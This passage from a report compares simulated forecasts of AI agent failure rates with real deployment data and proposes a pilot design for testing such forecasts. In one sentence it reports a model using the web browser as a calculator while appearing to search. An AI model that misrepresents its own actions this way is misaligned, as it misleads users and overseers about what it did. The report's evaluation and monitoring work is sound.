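Several studies from 2026 compared simulations with real use. Together they checked the risk per use, the amount of use and the external risk, but none compared a predicted survival curve with weeks of work by the same agent.

Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of risk per use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the end and had a new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies was their forecast of the rate after the new model's release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehavior, including earlier releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

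This is less impressive than it sounds, because common kinds of misbehavior tend to remain common. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rates in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the hypothetical busy agent's true risk per step were 2.5 times higher than estimated, its chance of getting through two weeks without a failure would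 be 21% instead of 50%. If the risk were 2.5 times lower, the chance would be 69%.

Rates also drifted after release. The typical change within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of the drift. A risk measured in the first week may therefore be out of date by the fourth.

A study at the digital bank Nubank shows how a simulation can get the amount of use wrong. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customer-service conversations for four versions of an agent. The simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, and the simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. This establishes little, because with only four versions a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with no true relationship.

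Simulated customers sent at least six messages in 55% of conversations, compared with 24% for real customers. Because conversation length differs, the simulation would give the wrong risk per conversation even if its risk per message were right. Nubank could correct this by combining the simulated risk per message with message counts from its real logs. The simulator also made up the results of actions that change records, so it did not test delays, lasting changes to records or side effects.

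The model that simulates the customer also affects an agent's success rate. In an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues with real users in four countries, described in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the model. Compared with real users, simulated ones made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction factor wouldn't work for both.

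Ahmed and Khalil come closest to checking external risks. They counted setbacks in the Cairo project, such as empty shelves and late rides, and instructed their simulator to reproduce the rates. The simulated and real rates were compatible for six of eight kinds of setback. This is a weak test, because some of the real rates come from only two to six cases. For example, technicians finished late in three of five real cases. Measuring that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 13 projects of the same size.

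In the simulation, the wiring technicians kept all 20 of their promises because of an error in the simulator's data. Ahmed and Khalil estimated how many lamps agents that had a page of advice would have lost to realistic delays. They would have lost about 0.04 lamps per run to delays of 30 to 60 minutes, but between 1.2 and 2.3 to two-hour delays on the day of collection. A forecast therefore needs the length and timing of external events as well as their rate. Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict how an agent would do with real workers.

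Anthropic described Project Vend as a logical next step after Vending-Bench, but its report on the month-long shop trial includes no numerical forecast to compare with the results.

### A pilot that tests the forecast

Before a pilot starts, the tester should write a forecast that records the expected steps per day, the risk per step, the external risk per day and what counts as a failure. For the invented busy role, the forecast would be 90% survival after two days, 70% after seven and 50% after 14. If the agents match the two-day figure but fall below the 14-day figure, the hazard may be rising or the load may have grown, and the tester needs to be able to tell which from the log.

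Besides the usual counters, the log needs four things:

- the number of steps per day for each kind of work
- every outage, expired login and late reply, including those the agent survived
- the date of every change to the model, instructions or tools
- every correction or restart by a person

Musa and Ackerman suggested building usage meters into software so that customers could report a transaction count regularly and with every failure. Usage is easy to count for agents, which already record their steps. Failures are harder to count, because customers may not report minor ones and some remain hidden for weeks. The pilot should therefore include inspections at fixed times, even when everything seems to be working.

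If a supervisor stops an agent that is about to delete the wrong file, the run has not failed, but treating it as an ordinary censored run would make the agent look too safe. A simple solution is to report two results, one that counts such interventions as failures and one that doesn't.

The tester can measure what compression leaves out by running the same work at full speed and at its real pace. With the invented numbers, about 100 runs at each pace would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 95% and 82% survival in the quiet role. Detecting the gap between 57% and 50% in the busy role would take more than 700. Missing external risks therefore take fewer runs to detect in quiet roles. *SimVerity* (2026), which concerns agents in physical deployments, focuses on a similar quantity, how often a pass in simulation becomes an observed failure. In both invented roles, 13% of runs that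 pass the compressed test would fail over 14 real days, even if the agent made the same decisions.

These sample sizes assume that runs fail independently. Fifty agents working during the same two weeks provide 700 agent-days of evidence about individual logins, but only 14 days of evidence about outages at a shared provider. If no outage occurs in that time, the 95% upper limit on the outage rate is about 0.21 per day. At that rate, the chance of getting through the next two weeks without an outage is only 5%. Adding agents doesn't lower this limit, so the tester has to run a longer pilot or use the provider's record of past outages.

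The results can also improve the forecast for the next agent. Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2009), in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, fit a model that links laboratory tests to failures in customer use, then use it to predict how a new product will perform in the same conditions. An operator could do the same with one agent's compressed tests and pilot runs. The external risk might be almost the same for a new agent if the tools, logins and provider don't change, but the operator would need to test the risk per step again.
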